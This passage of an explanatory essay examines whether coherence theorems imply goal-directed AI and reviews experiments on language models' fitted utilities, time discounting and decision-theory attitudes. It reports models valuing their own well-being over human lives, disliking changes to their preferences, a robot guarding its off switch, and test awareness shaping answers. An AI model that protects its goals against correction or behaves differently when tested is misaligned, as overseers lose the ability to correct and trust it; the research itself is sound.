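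Bales argues that an AI can avoid exploitation without maximizing expected utility, because it can safely violate the continuity axiom. Suppose an AI regards some catastrophe as infinitely bad. It would pay a penny to remove a 10 percent risk of the catastrophe, a one-in-a-billion risk, or any smaller one. This violates continuity, so the AI isn't an expected-utility maximizer in the theorem's sense. But each penny buys a real reduction in risk, so the AI isn't guaranteed a loss. It also wouldn't necessarily give £100 to a swindler who promised to prevent the catastrophe, since it could probably reduce the risk more by spending the money elsewhere. Arguments about the far future often involve enormous or infinite stakes, so they are a likely place for continuity to fail.

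### An agent that escapes the pump

Bales accepts that money pumps can support the other three axioms, but the philosopher Elliott Thornley disagrees about completeness. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) examined the theorems that AI researchers had cited and found none proving that agents must maximize expected utility to avoid dominated strategies. One strategy dominates another if it is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. Leonard Savage's theorem, for instance, derives both probabilities and utilities from an agent's preferences, but like von Neumann and Morgenstern's, it isn't about dominated strategies. The "complete class theorem" is, but it assumes completeness and transitivity.

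Thornley gives the example of someone who has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If they were indifferent, adding a dollar to either one would make them prefer it, as it would with two identical piles of cash. But they may still have no preference between the album and the egg plus a dollar. Thornley calls this a preferential gap, and it violates completeness.

A dealer can try to exploit the gap by offering the album for the egg, then offering the egg back for the album plus a dollar. Someone who accepts both swaps has the egg again but is a dollar poorer. However, their preferences don't require them to accept either swap. Thornley suggests that such agents never choose an option worse than one they have already turned down. Someone who follows this rule can swap the egg for the album but must then refuse to buy the egg back, and refusing goes against none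 of their preferences.

Thornley shows that the rule blocks every money pump that exploits incomplete preferences. The rule also never makes an agent act against its preferences, as long as the agent knows which trades are coming, can predict its own later choices and has transitive strict preferences. If the chess robot had a wide enough gap between playing on and being switched off, its preferences wouldn't require it to use any resources to guard the plug, so Omohundro's prediction wouldn't follow.

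The condition about transitivity may be hard to meet. Doody, in *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity*, considers the principle that you shouldn't prefer one option to another if the other never does worse. Doody argues that any plausible decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences will violate transitivity if it includes this principle. Three boxes whose contents depend on a coin toss show the conflict:

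| Box | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Egg | Album |
| Sweetened | Egg and $1 | Album and $1 |
| Swapped | Album and $2 | Egg and $2 |

The sweetened box is better than the plain one however the coin lands. The swapped box offers the same even chance of egg or album as the sweetened one, plus another dollar, so the person should prefer it to the sweetened box and, by transitivity, to the plain one. But if $2 is too little to settle the choice between egg and album, the plain box never does worse than the swapped one, so the principle rules out preferring the swapped box to the plain one. Thornley's guarantee therefore applies only to agents that give up the principle. Giving up the principle seems acceptable, since an agent could judge the boxes by their chances of each prize, but it is a further assumption about how such an agent would decide.

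Bales suspects that the argument for completeness succeeds if we only want to model behavior. Someone who swaps the egg for the album, then refuses to swap back for the egg minus a dollar, acts just like a maximizer who slightly prefers the album. But we can describe them this way only after they have chosen, because a gap in their preferences allowed them to go either way before the first swap.

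*Savage's Axioms Make Dominated Acts Expected Utility Maxima* (2026) describes a proof that agents who satisfy Savage's axioms for consistent preferences are sometimes indifferent between two options even when one dominates the other, meaning it is better whatever happens. Suppose some positive whole number is certain to come up, but the agent gives each particular number a probability of zero, which Savage's framework allows. Option B gives 1/n more utility than option A if the number n comes up, so B dominates A. But the first thousand numbers have a combined probability of zero, and for every later number the gain is less than a thousandth. The same reasoning works for the first million numbers, or any larger cutoff, so B's expected advantage is zero.

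This proof requires infinitely many possible states and a distribution that the usual rules of probability don't permit, so it gives little reason to expect a real AI to make mistakes. But it shows that the link between maximizing expected utility and avoiding dominated options depends on mathematical assumptions that the coherence argument usually leaves out.

### Every behavior maximizes something

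Even if a capable AI did act as though it maximized expected utility, the label alone would predict nothing, because it fits any system. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, put this objection into a formula. Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, constructs a utility function for any system whatever. Let h be everything that has happened so far and a the next action. Then

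U(h, a) = 1 if the system would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

The system gets 1 at every step by following its actual policy, and any other policy gets less. One of Shah's examples is a robot that constantly twitches. If random numbers drive its motors, it maximizes this function, but it won't gather resources to twitch for longer. We can even describe the owner of the paintings as a maximizer, by supposing that it prefers to own C after the first trade, B after the second and A after the third by more than the dollars it pays.

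Bales rejects the claim about prediction for this reason. A forecaster can avoid the problem by considering only utility functions over states of the world, such as who owns which painting and how much money each person has, and ignoring how those states came about. The owner of the paintings then no longer counts as a maximizer. But this assumes something about what the system values, and neither the money pump nor the theorem supports that assumption.

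Some useful systems might not fit that assumption. *Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will doom us all* (2026) describes an AI trader whose utility depends on its own actions. If the trade that a pure profit-maximizer would make is legal, the trader gets a utility of 1 for making it. If that trade is illegal, the trader gets 1 for making no trade. The trader could be very good at its job and perfectly consistent, and no amount of profit would lead it to choose an illegal trade. Existing chess programs, which beat every human, are narrower still. They choose only among legal moves, so their options don't include taking over other computers.

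The post concludes that people should argue directly about which kinds of agents are easier to train, which are more competitive, and which would survive once AI systems do the research. Training a law-abiding AI trader might take two runs, one for an unrestricted trader and one for a system that copies only its legal trades, which would be expensive but possible. With a superintelligence, the second run might come too late, because the unrestricted system could do great harm before anyone trained the copy.

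Shah accepts that advanced AI may have goals. He agrees that nobody would build an intelligent machine just to twitch, and he expects a system with an explicit utility function to pursue goals in most cases, because a function that someone can write down must be fairly simple. But these are claims about what people build, so they need evidence about AI development.

### Sources of pressure toward consistency

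The coherence argument is best defended without claiming that it is a proof. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replies to Shah that the arguments still give a reason to expect systems to move toward such behavior. AI Impacts, in *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), likewise accepts that coherence doesn't logically require goal-directed behavior, but expects some pressure toward coherence in systems that already pursue goals to some extent.

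Training could supply this pressure. Suppose engineers reward an AI for the money a warehouse has left at the end of each day. If the AI keeps switching among three suppliers and paying a fee each time, it earns less reward, and gradient descent makes the switching less likely. Shah can still write down a utility function that favors endless switching, but training doesn't reward the AI according to that function. This is a good reply for systems trained on scored outcomes, as in much reinforcement learning, but it supports consistency only about the outcomes that affect the score.

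Self-modification might also push a system toward expected-utility maximization. An agent is reflectively stable if it wouldn't choose to change how it makes decisions. The owner of the paintings seems unstable, because it could save money by removing the circle from its preferences. Yudkowsky and Soares rely on a similar process when they expect a mature AI to settle its internal conflicts.

Bales points out that the edit also has a drawback. Suppose the owner builds a successor that still prefers A to B and B to C, but now prefers A to C. The successor will pay to exchange C for A. The owner would have paid for the opposite exchange, so by the owner's standards the successor wastes money and ends up with a worse painting. The edit is worthwhile if a dealer keeps coming back, but perhaps not if no dealer ever appears.

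Reflection might also lead an agent away from ordinary expected-utility reasoning. Suppose a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. After tails, it asks the agent for $100. After heads, it pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid after tails. Before the toss, an agent that can edit itself should make sure it would pay after tails, since this is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950 on average. But an agent that sees tails and calculates expected utility from what it now knows will keep its $100.

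A reflectively stable agent has to follow the plan that looked best before the toss, as updateless decision theory recommends. Bales notes that Scott Garrabrant thinks the coherence argument fails under a rival decision theory. One could answer that the agent still maximizes expected utility when it chooses a whole plan. But a forecaster would then have to know which possibilities the agent considered when it chose the plan, including those it has since ruled out.

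Researchers also keep using expected utility because they have no equally good formal theory of agents that pursue goals less strictly. Mathematicians have described agents that violate continuity, or both continuity and completeness, but these models predict less because they assume less. The lack of a good alternative is a sound reason to study ideal agents, but less of a reason to trust forecasts based on them. Physicists know when Newton's theory of gravity stops being accurate, but nobody has comparable rules for when an animal, a person or a language model will depart from expected utility. Bales recommends using several models together, including game theory and informal ideas about goals, and expecting all of them to miss something.

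### What could discipline plans for the distant future?

Friedman's as-if argument suggests that an AI could act like an expected-utility maximizer without consistent preferences stored anywhere inside it, just as his billiard players shoot as though they had done the calculations. This would avoid the disputes above only if something corrected the AI's mistakes, even in its plans for the distant future.

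Exploitation could penalize an AI today for having circular preferences about the far future. If the AI has circular preferences among three plans for the year 3000, a dealer can charge it a fee now each time it changes its chosen plan. But the AI can avoid this exploitation either by ranking the plans consistently or by not caring about the year 3000 at all. An agent that gives no weight to anything after next Friday can still satisfy all four axioms. So even if competence guaranteed consistent preferences, it wouldn't establish the premise Horizon.

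Billiard players also learn from missed shots, a kind of correction that money pumps don't provide. A player who always aims slightly to the left is consistent, but the misses show the player what to change. Training can correct an AI in this way only when results arrive in time, so it can't correct plans for the next thousand years. *Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will doom us all* notes that a trading AI's profits are known every day, while courts take far longer to decide whether a trade was legal, so it is much easier to train an AI to make money than to obey the law.

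Skills learned from quick feedback may work over longer periods. A forester can plant oaks to be felled in 150 years without having watched any oak grow that long, because general knowledge about soil and trees is enough. An AI trained on tasks that last hours or days might likewise learn planning methods that work over centuries. If someone gave it a goal for the year 3000, it might then choose how to pursue that goal almost as well as an ideal agent would.

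Knowing how oaks grow doesn't make anyone want timber in 150 years. Foresters plant oaks because they care about their descendants, or because a landowner pays them. An AI's ability to plan could therefore grow much faster than its concern for the distant future, and no theorem about consistent preferences rules this out. Researchers have to measure what trained systems prefer to find out whether the two grow together.

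## Do trained models have stable preferences that reach into the far future?

Researchers can test the premises Goals and Horizon, at least in part, by asking language models what they prefer and checking whether the answers are consistent. They usually have a model choose one outcome from each of many pairs, then look for a utility function that would explain the choices.

### Fitting a utility function to a model's choices

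Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, used this method on 23 language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as the model receiving a kayak, the model becoming a fry cook at McDonald's, global poverty falling by 10 percent, and an asteroid devastating the Earth. They described two events at a time and asked the model which it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. In most experiments they asked each question ten times, and they also swapped the order of the two events. Because 500 events make 124,750 pairs, they asked only about a selection of pairs likely to be informative.

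A model may answer the same question differently on different tries, so Mazeika and colleagues treat the utility of each event as a random quantity with a normal distribution (a bell curve). The probability that the model chooses x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) ÷ √(σx² + σy²)),

where μ is an event's average utility, σ² is its variance, and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than z. If x has an average utility of 1, y has an average of 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x with probability Φ(1), or about 84 percent. A program adjusts the averages and variances until these probabilities match the model's answers as closely as possible.

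Larger models gave more consistent answers. In the largest models, fewer than 1 percent of sets of three events produced circular preferences (A over B, B over C, and C over A), like those of the agent that kept trading its paintings. Choosing by coin flip would produce them in a quarter of sets. The fitted utilities also predicted larger models' choices more accurately. In larger models, the utility of a gamble was closer to the average utility of its prizes, as it would be for an expected-utility maximizer. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 percent of the time.

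Some of these preferences were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. But the results on power give only limited support to the pessimists. Larger models were more opposed to an AI gaining power by force. Models moderately favored other kinds of power, regardless of size. Larger models also disliked futures in which their strongest preferences had reversed, which resembles Bostrom's prediction that agents will protect their goals, but Mazeika and colleagues note that this doesn't show that current models actively resist such changes.

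### How much the answers depend on the question

When a model has no clear preference between two events, it often picks the same answer letter regardless of which event is listed first. GPT-4o tended to answer "A", while Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favored "B". Averaging over both orders turns this habit into a 50–50 split, which Mazeika and colleagues interpret as indifference. They support this interpretation by showing that averaging makes the fitted utilities much better at predicting held-out choices.

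However, a model with one of Thornley's preferential gaps, like the person who can't rank the Fabergé egg and the wedding album, might also give the same letter every time. A question that allows only two answers therefore can't show by itself that a model's preferences are complete. Researchers could try to distinguish the two cases as Thornley does, by adding a dollar to one option.

A small model's choices can depend entirely on the order of the options. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) reports that Llama 3.2 3B always chose the first option, so its answers revealed nothing about what it valued. The much larger Llama 3.3 70B had a weaker order bias, and GPT-4o had little or none.

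Models' preferences also seem fairly stable under small changes in wording. Mazeika and colleagues translated their questions into six other languages, added typing errors, rephrased the questions, relabeled the options and placed the questions after long passages of computer code. For both GPT-4o and its smaller version, utilities stayed highly correlated across these variations. Huang and Diggans (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, asked nine open-weight models about air travel, restaurants and consumer products, and found that the answers depended more on the model than on the wording of the prompt.

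All these changes leave the situation in the question the same, and larger differences appear when researchers change the situation or how they ask about values. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) summarizes earlier work in which the apparent consistency of a model's values depended strongly on the method of asking. It also cites *Alignment Revisited* (2025), which found substantial differences between the preferences models state and the choices they make in concrete scenarios.

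A model's apparent preferences can change when the same choice is described differently. *What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) had models divide a sum of money between themselves and another player who had no power to punish them. Most offered close to half. When the same payoffs were presented as a foreign exchange trade, the models kept much more, and two versions of Llama 4 kept everything. The models' written reasoning suggests that the original version led them to draw on academic research about such games, while the currency version didn't. Their apparent preference for fairness may therefore have come partly from what they had learned about how people behave in a well-known experiment.

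### Whether a preferred outcome motivates a model

A utility function might describe a model's answers accurately without motivating anything else the model does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this with seven models. They first repeated the pairwise questions, asking about government policies and about saving the lives of people of different nationalities, people of different religions and animals of different species. The fitted utilities correctly predicted an average of 94 percent of held-out choices, reproducing the earlier finding of consistent preferences.

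They then asked the models to enter a competition by writing an essay, a summary of a grant proposal, a report on a technical failure or a translation from Chinese. They promised that if the entry won, a sponsor would pay for a particular outcome. In one version of the prompt, this outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking, and in the other from the bottom third. Three language models judged which entry was better without knowing what the sponsor had promised.

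If the models had worked harder for outcomes they preferred, the first version should have won clearly more than half the time. It won 51.2 percent of the comparisons that weren't ties, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could do better work, since entries written after a direct appeal to try hard won about 77 percent of comparisons against entries written without one. Even when the prize was saving 1,000 lives, the models wrote no better than when there was no prize. Entries written for a clearly harmful prize did worse, winning only about 40 percent of comparisons against entries written for no prize.

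This is good evidence against treating a fitted utility function as a goal. However, post-training may have taught the models to work equally well for any acceptable cause, as a conscientious doctor treats likable and unlikable patients with the same care. The preferences might then be real without affecting the quality of the work. Even so, a forecaster who assumed the models would put more effort into what they valued would have been wrong.

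Zhou and Ackerman didn't test the most advanced models, and effort is only one way a preference could affect behavior. They report that Slama and colleagues found that models' donation advice and refusals were in line with their measured preferences, but that effects on task performance were mixed or absent. Advice and refusals are important actions for a system that mainly answers people. We should therefore expect measured preferences to predict some kinds of behavior much better than others.

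### Money now or more money later

Researchers have mostly studied the Horizon premise with a method borrowed from psychology, offering models a choice between a smaller sum soon and a larger one later. Mazeika and colleagues offered models $1,000 immediately or a different sum after 1 to 60 months. By varying the later sum, they estimated the amount each model treated as equivalent to $1,000 now.

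GPT-4o's answers fit a hyperbolic curve much better than the exponential curve that a constant discount factor produces. On a hyperbolic curve, a sum n years away is worth 1 ÷ (1 + kn) of its immediate value, where k measures impatience. Larger models generally fit this curve more closely, although Mazeika and colleagues' main analysis excluded models whose answers produced no consistent curve. Because a hyperbolic curve falls more slowly than an exponential one at long delays, they concluded that the models that fit it place considerable weight on the future.

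The choice of curve matters enormously over long periods. Suppose an agent values money a year away at half its immediate value:

| Delay | Exponential curve | Hyperbolic curve (k = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 5 years | 0.03 | 0.17 |
| 1,000 years | about 10⁻³⁰¹ | 0.001 |

The longest delay in the experiment was five years, so we can't use the fitted curve to establish whether a model gives any weight at all to the year 3000. An agent that followed the hyperbolic curve that far might still make a small sacrifice today for a very large benefit in a thousand years, but this prediction extends the curve to 200 times the longest delay tested.

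Although hyperbolic discounting supports Horizon, it counts against Goals because it makes an agent's preferences less stable than an ideal agent's. A standard test, which *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) adapts for language models, includes a choice between $100 in 30 days and $110 in 31 days. Someone who discounts hyperbolically may decide to wait the extra day, then change their mind after 30 days and take the $100. An agent like this would keep abandoning its long-term plans when the time came to make sacrifices for them.

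*EconEvals* (2025) found more orderly choices. It asked 16 models to choose, on behalf of a user, between $100 now and a larger sum in a month, six months, a year or five years. The models' choices implied annual interest rates from 3.8 percent for GPT-5 mini to 11.4 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Newer models were generally more consistent, and adding different names for the user had almost no effect.

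These rates are close to those in everyday finance, which suggests that the models were giving sensible financial advice. The choices don't show that the models lack concern for the far future, even though discounting all benefits at 5 percent a year would make a benefit in 1,000 years almost worthless. Someone who cared only about the year 3000 would also take $100 now over $104 next year if they could invest at 5 percent, because they would have more money to leave to the future. Choices about money show how much an agent cares about later outcomes only if we know what it could do with the money in the meantime.

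Other experiments found much less stable answers. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) offered 12 models small sums with delays of up to four weeks. Grok-3 gave the same answer in every trial, while Llama 3.1 8B's answers to the same question varied widely. DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini became much more patient when the prompt told them to be future-oriented, but GPT-4o became less patient. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), most models' choices didn't follow the pattern expected of people, who become less willing to wait as the delay grows and more willing as the extra reward grows.

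*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could choose sensibly when given a time horizon. The models chose between $20,000 in six months and at least $100,000 in ten years. Some prompts added a deadline of between one and five years, so only the smaller sum would arrive in time. Qwen3-4B, a small model, still chose the larger sum about half the time, and its choice depended mostly on where that sum appeared in the question. Several leading models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, chose correctly at least 95 percent of the time.

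Rios-Sialer and colleagues also found that Qwen3-4B's internal activity distinguished time periods ranging from seconds to centuries. By adjusting this activity, they could make the model favor long-term or short-term options. The model evidently has some representation of a century, but this doesn't mean it has preferences about what happens a century from now.

### The Federal Reserve job-search experiment

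Choosing between two sums of money requires little planning, so Cook and colleagues also gave models a problem in which they had to decide repeatedly whether to wait. The model plays an unemployed worker who receives one job offer a day. It can accept the offer and earn that wage every day for the rest of its life, or refuse, collect a day's unemployment benefit and see a new offer the next day. The prompt gives the likely range of wages and a small daily chance of dying.

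The lowest wage a worker will accept reveals its discount factor. Suppose the benefit is $50, tomorrow's offer is equally likely to be $100 or $200, and there is no risk of death. A worker with an offer of $100 loses $50 today by refusing it. In return, the worker has an even chance of a job tomorrow that pays $100 more every day. With a discount factor of β per day, refusing is worthwhile if

½ × $100 × β ÷ (1 − β) > $50,

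which is true when β is more than 0.5. A worker who takes the $100 job must therefore have a discount factor of 0.5 or less, if it is choosing optimally.

Cook and colleagues applied this reasoning to eight open-weight models with between 7 and 27 billion parameters. They first checked whether each model generally refused low wages and accepted high ones, with a clear switching point between them. Gemma 3, the largest, almost always did. The smallest, Mistral v0.3, accepted nearly every offer, so they couldn't explain its behavior with any discount factor. Where they could estimate a discount factor, the averages were mostly between 0.2 and 0.8.

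Taken literally, these numbers imply extreme impatience. At 0.8 per day, $100 a year away would be worth far less than a trillionth of a cent today. The models in *EconEvals* valued it at $89 to $96. No reasonable adviser would value money in both ways. Testing different models could explain some of the difference, but hardly all of it.

More likely, the job-search task measures something besides patience. The models were instructed to maximize their lifetime income, so a model that followed this instruction perfectly would discount later wages only for the risk of death. A low estimate of patience may just mean that the model didn't work out how valuable waiting was. Many people would also accept a good job offer without calculating what might come along next week. When an agent makes mistakes, we can't tell from its choices alone whether it cares little about the future or plans badly for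 it.

The estimated discount factors also varied too much to describe a fixed trait. When the wages and benefits changed but the model and story stayed the same, the estimates typically had a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.3. Cook and colleagues then replaced the job search with a story about selling an asset, without changing the underlying problem. Mistral Small 3.1's estimate was about 0.46 higher in the job-search version than in the asset version, while Phi 4's was about 0.38 lower.

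In the simpler games about dividing money, the models' offers barely depended on the amount at stake. Cook and colleagues could also make those offers more or less generous by adjusting the models' internal activity. Similar adjustments in the job-search task worked well for Phi 4 but had no effect on Gemma 3. Cook and colleagues concluded that the models' preferences became less coherent as the task became more complex. This is a problem for far-future forecasts, because a plan lasting centuries would be far more complex than a job search. But the models they tested were small, and more advanced ones might have more coherent preferences.

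Measurements of patience have limited value even for humans. According to *Why wait?* (2026), discount rates from laboratory experiments only weakly predict how people behave elsewhere. The experiments on language models also covered very short periods compared with those in the arguments about cosmic resources or alien civilizations:

| Source | Choice | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|
| Mazyaki and colleagues | A few cents sooner or later | 4 weeks |
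| *Behavioral Economics of AI* | $100, or $110 a day later | 31 days |
| Mazeika and colleagues | $1,000 now or another sum later | 5 years |
| *EconEvals* | $100 now or more later | 5 years |
| Rios-Sialer and colleagues | $20,000 in six months or more later | 10 years |
| Cook and colleagues | Take a job or wait for a better one | No fixed limit, since wages continue until death |

### Stated concern for the long-term future

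Models often express much more concern for the future when people ask them about moral priorities. In informal tests in May 2026, leading chatbots asked to name the morally best jobs usually put work on preventing catastrophes near the top, especially catastrophes caused by AI. But when asked where they would give money, most of the same chatbots put global health first, and many didn't mention AI. Small changes in wording also affected the answers.

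A single ranking of possible futures would not easily explain this difference. There are practical reasons to recommend one cause for a career and another for a donation, but the models may also be drawing on different bodies of writing. Much of the advice about choosing a career that does good comes from people who worry about humanity's long-term survival, while advice about effective donations often concerns malaria and other diseases. Post-training could strengthen such answers by rewarding the model for sounding thoughtful and well informed. Preventing a catastrophe would also save people alive today, so recommending this work doesn't require any concern for the distant future.

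Learning a value from text doesn't make it any less real, since people also learn values from books. A forecast depends on whether the value affects a model's choices when nobody has asked about it. Slama and colleagues' results on donation advice suggest that a model's stated priorities could influence the people who consult it. Such influence is very different from a model secretly saving resources for the next million years.

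None of these experiments offered a choice whose main payoff was centuries away. Researchers could run one without waiting centuries, because they would only need to observe the choice. They could, for example, give an AI agent a real budget for preserving a library's records and let it choose between cheap storage that lasts 20 years and expensive storage that lasts 1,000. If the agent bought the expensive storage only when the librarian wanted the records to last, it would be adopting the librarian's horizon, much as the leading models followed the deadlines in Rios-Sialer and colleagues' prompts. If it kept buying the expensive storage after the librarian had asked for the cheap kind, that would be some evidence that it had a long horizon of its own.

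## Do models reason from distant consequences, and does that reasoning steer them?

An AI agent that kept buying thousand-year storage would have a long horizon, but it might never have thought about aliens, simulators or the uses of distant galaxies. A forecast based on an ideal agent will come true only if the system also draws the far-future conclusion (the premise Reasoning) and behaves accordingly (Action). Researchers have tested these premises mainly by giving models the argument, or a puzzle with the same structure, and observing their choices.

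### Steering models toward the cosmic host

The most direct test is a 2026 project, *Cosmic Host Moral Parliament*, which examined whether a written constitution in the prompt could make models defer to the norms of the cosmic host. "Cosmic host" is Bostrom's term for the civilizations, simulators or gods whose preferences might dominate the universe.

Language models wrote the constitutions. They started from 37 principles based on those Anthropic had published for Claude, and six simulated delegates proposed amendments to each principle. Five delegates represented human traditions such as Kantian ethics and the Kyoto School, and the sixth argued for cooperation with the host. One version of the constitution assumed a 10 percent credence in the host and another assumed 90 percent. A separate constitution kept only the decision theory, under which the model should choose policies that it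 would want similar agents everywhere to follow. It left out aliens, simulations and human welfare.

The models then responded to 30 scenarios that language models had written in the style of science fiction, fantasy and myth. In each scenario, they chose from three answers, one that put human welfare first, one that put reducing suffering first, and one that followed cosmic norms. Most models answered each scenario three times under each condition, but some answered only once.

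Without a constitution, models rarely chose the cosmic answer. Gemini 3 Pro chose it 18 percent of the time, compared with 3 to 7 percent for two Claude Opus models and 0 to 11 percent for two GPT models. Almost every model usually ranked it last, and even Gemini did so 66 percent of the time.

Gemini's answers shifted readily with the constitution. The 90 percent constitution raised Gemini 3 Pro's share of cosmic answers by 17 percentage points, and the 10 percent constitution lowered it by 15. The decision-theory constitution, which doesn't mention the cosmos, raised it by 25 points. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the successor model, the 90 percent constitution raised the share by 12 points and the decision-theory constitution raised it by 26.

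OpenAI's models mostly kept to reducing suffering. GPT-5.4 hardly moved, and GPT-5.1 chose the cosmic answer less often under the 90 percent constitution than without it. Anthropic's models responded in three different ways to the same document:

| Model | Human welfare | Reducing suffering | Cosmic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −18 | +15 | +4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −14 | +5 | +10 |
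| Claude Opus 4.6 | −3 | 0 | +3 |

(Changes in percentage points under the 90 percent constitution.)

With 30 scenarios and three runs, each percentage rests on 90 answers, so the 3-point change for Opus 4.6 is about three answers. The 90 answers also aren't independent, because a model tends to answer the same scenario the same way. If we count each scenario only once and ignore that both conditions used the same scenarios, the standard error of Gemini 3 Pro's 17-point change is about 11 points. Two versions of Gemini moved in the same direction under two constitutions, which is more convincing than the 17-point change alone.

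Even if the shift is real, its cause is unclear. The 90 percent constitution gave absolute priority to preventing severe suffering, and in one scenario this rule led several models to abandon the cosmic answer they had chosen without any constitution. The decision-theory constitution may have moved Gemini further because it had no such rule. The experimenter also didn't try a constitution of similar length with its argument scrambled, which would have shown whether Gemini was following the argument or just responding to an unusual prompt. In one set of group discussions, Gemini 3 Pro received the 10 percent constitution and insisted that the figure was 90 percent, while Claude and GPT models kept quoting the correct passage. This happened in both runs but not in later attempts.

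The study is small, but it suggests that models from different companies have different defaults, and that a page of philosophy in the prompt overrides some of these defaults more easily than others. It gives the optimists little support on Reasoning, because the models were given the conclusion and seldom favored it when they had to rely on their own defaults. In a long debate between two copies of Opus 4.1, the copy told to be more sympathetic to the cosmic host had conceded by about the 24th turn.

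### Knowing a decision theory and following it

To cooperate with distant civilizations for Bostrom's reasons, an AI would almost certainly need to understand the decision theory behind them. In 2024, Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues published a set of questions that measures this ability separately from the inclination to use it. The capability questions have correct answers, such as what causal decision theory recommends in a particular case. The attitude questions cover what the model itself would do or recommend when the theories disagree. According to the research group Epoch AI, the current version has 407 capability questions and 130 attitude questions, and random guessing would get 40 percent of the capability questions right.

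Newcomb's problem shows how the two kinds differ. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 describes two boxes. Box A holds $1,000. Box B holds $1 million if a predictor expected you to take only Box B, and nothing if it expected you to take both. The predictor has already filled the boxes.

Suppose the predictor is right 99 percent of the time. Evidential decision theory, which recommends the act that would be the best news, compares these amounts:

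- Taking only Box B: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000.
- Taking both boxes: 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000.

In Newcomb's problem, evidential decision theory recommends taking only Box B, which holds either $1,000,000 or nothing, whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05 percent of the time. Causal decision theory treats the contents as fixed, so it values taking both boxes at $1,000 more than taking only Box B, however likely Box B is to be full. If a model can explain this argument but says that it would take only Box B, it is able to reason by causal decision theory but inclined to choose against it.

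*Every major LLM is a 1 box smoking thirder*, an informal test of models available in early 2026, found that all of them took only Box B in Newcomb's problem. Anthropic reports that Claude models that understood decision theory better also agreed with the evidential answer more often, and that scores for both understanding and agreement rose when a model used more computation on each question.

The inclination may not be evidential, though, because evidential and functional decision theory give the same answer on most of these questions. They give different answers to a puzzle about blackmail, in which a perfect predictor sends an agent a letter demanding $100 million in exactly two cases: when there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or when there is a scandal, which costs $150 million, and the agent won't pay. If an agent that has received the letter pays, that means there is no scandal,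 so evidential decision theory recommends paying and losing $100 million instead of $150 million.

Functional decision theory compares whole policies. Suppose a scandal happens 1 percent of the time. An agent that always pays gets the letter whenever there is no scandal, so it loses 0.99 × $100 million + 0.01 × $150 million = $100.5 million on average. An agent that never pays gets the letter only when there is already a scandal, so it loses 0.01 × $150 million = $1.5 million on average, which makes refusing the better policy.

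Mythos 5 refused to pay. Anthropic examined 102 of the model's answers that explicitly considered functional decision theory or a close relative. In 90, the model concluded that functional and evidential decision theory agreed, and it always chose the answer they shared. In the other 12, it concluded that they disagreed, and it followed functional decision theory 10 times.

Mythos 5's response to the letter is impressive as philosophy, but it is weak evidence of what the model would do outside a test. In its reasoning, the model recognized the puzzle, named the paper it came from and noted the expected answer. Anthropic acknowledges that the model's awareness of being tested may have affected its choice.

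The attitude score also measures some things besides decision theory. In the discussion of *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a member of the team behind the questions gave the example of one about whether an assistant must warn a programmer when it notices that a training program will make an AI agent behave more in line with causal decision theory. Opus 4.7 answered no every time, which counts as a causal answer, but someone who prefers evidential decision theory could easily answer no too.

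The cosmic host experimenter used 81 of the attitude questions to check whether the constitutions had changed how models reasoned. Under the 90 percent constitution, agreement with evidential decision theory rose by 29 percentage points for Gemini 3 Pro, 12 for Opus 4.5 and 6 for GPT-5.1. Despite agreeing more with the theory, Opus 4.5 chose the cosmic answer only slightly more often. The standard version of OLMo 3.1, an open-weight model, gave more cosmic answers but moved toward causal decision theory, so it probably hadn't followed the argument. A model can therefore accept either a step in a far-future argument or its conclusion without accepting the other.

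### Choices in a game against a similar player

A game comes closer to testing Action because the model has to make a move instead of just judging one. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had nine models play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. They told each model how similar the other player was, from 0 to 100 percent, and collected ten choices at each level.

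Six of the models behaved much as an evidential agent would. They always defected at 0 percent similarity, reached full cooperation between 60 and 80 percent, and always cooperated at 100 percent. Their written reasoning often treated the similarity score as the probability that the other player would make the same choice. Most assumed that if the players differed, the other one would defect.

We can apply this reasoning to Yudkowsky and Soares's two prisoners, who serve two years each if both stay silent and three each if both inform. If only one informs, the informer serves one year and the other serves four. Suppose the other prisoner makes the same choice with probability b and otherwise informs. Staying silent then means an expected 2b + 4(1 − b) years and informing means three years, so silence is better when b is more than one half. In a few cases, a model assumed instead that the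 other player would otherwise make the opposite choice. Informing would then mean an expected 3b + 1(1 − b) years, and silence would be better only when b is more than three quarters.

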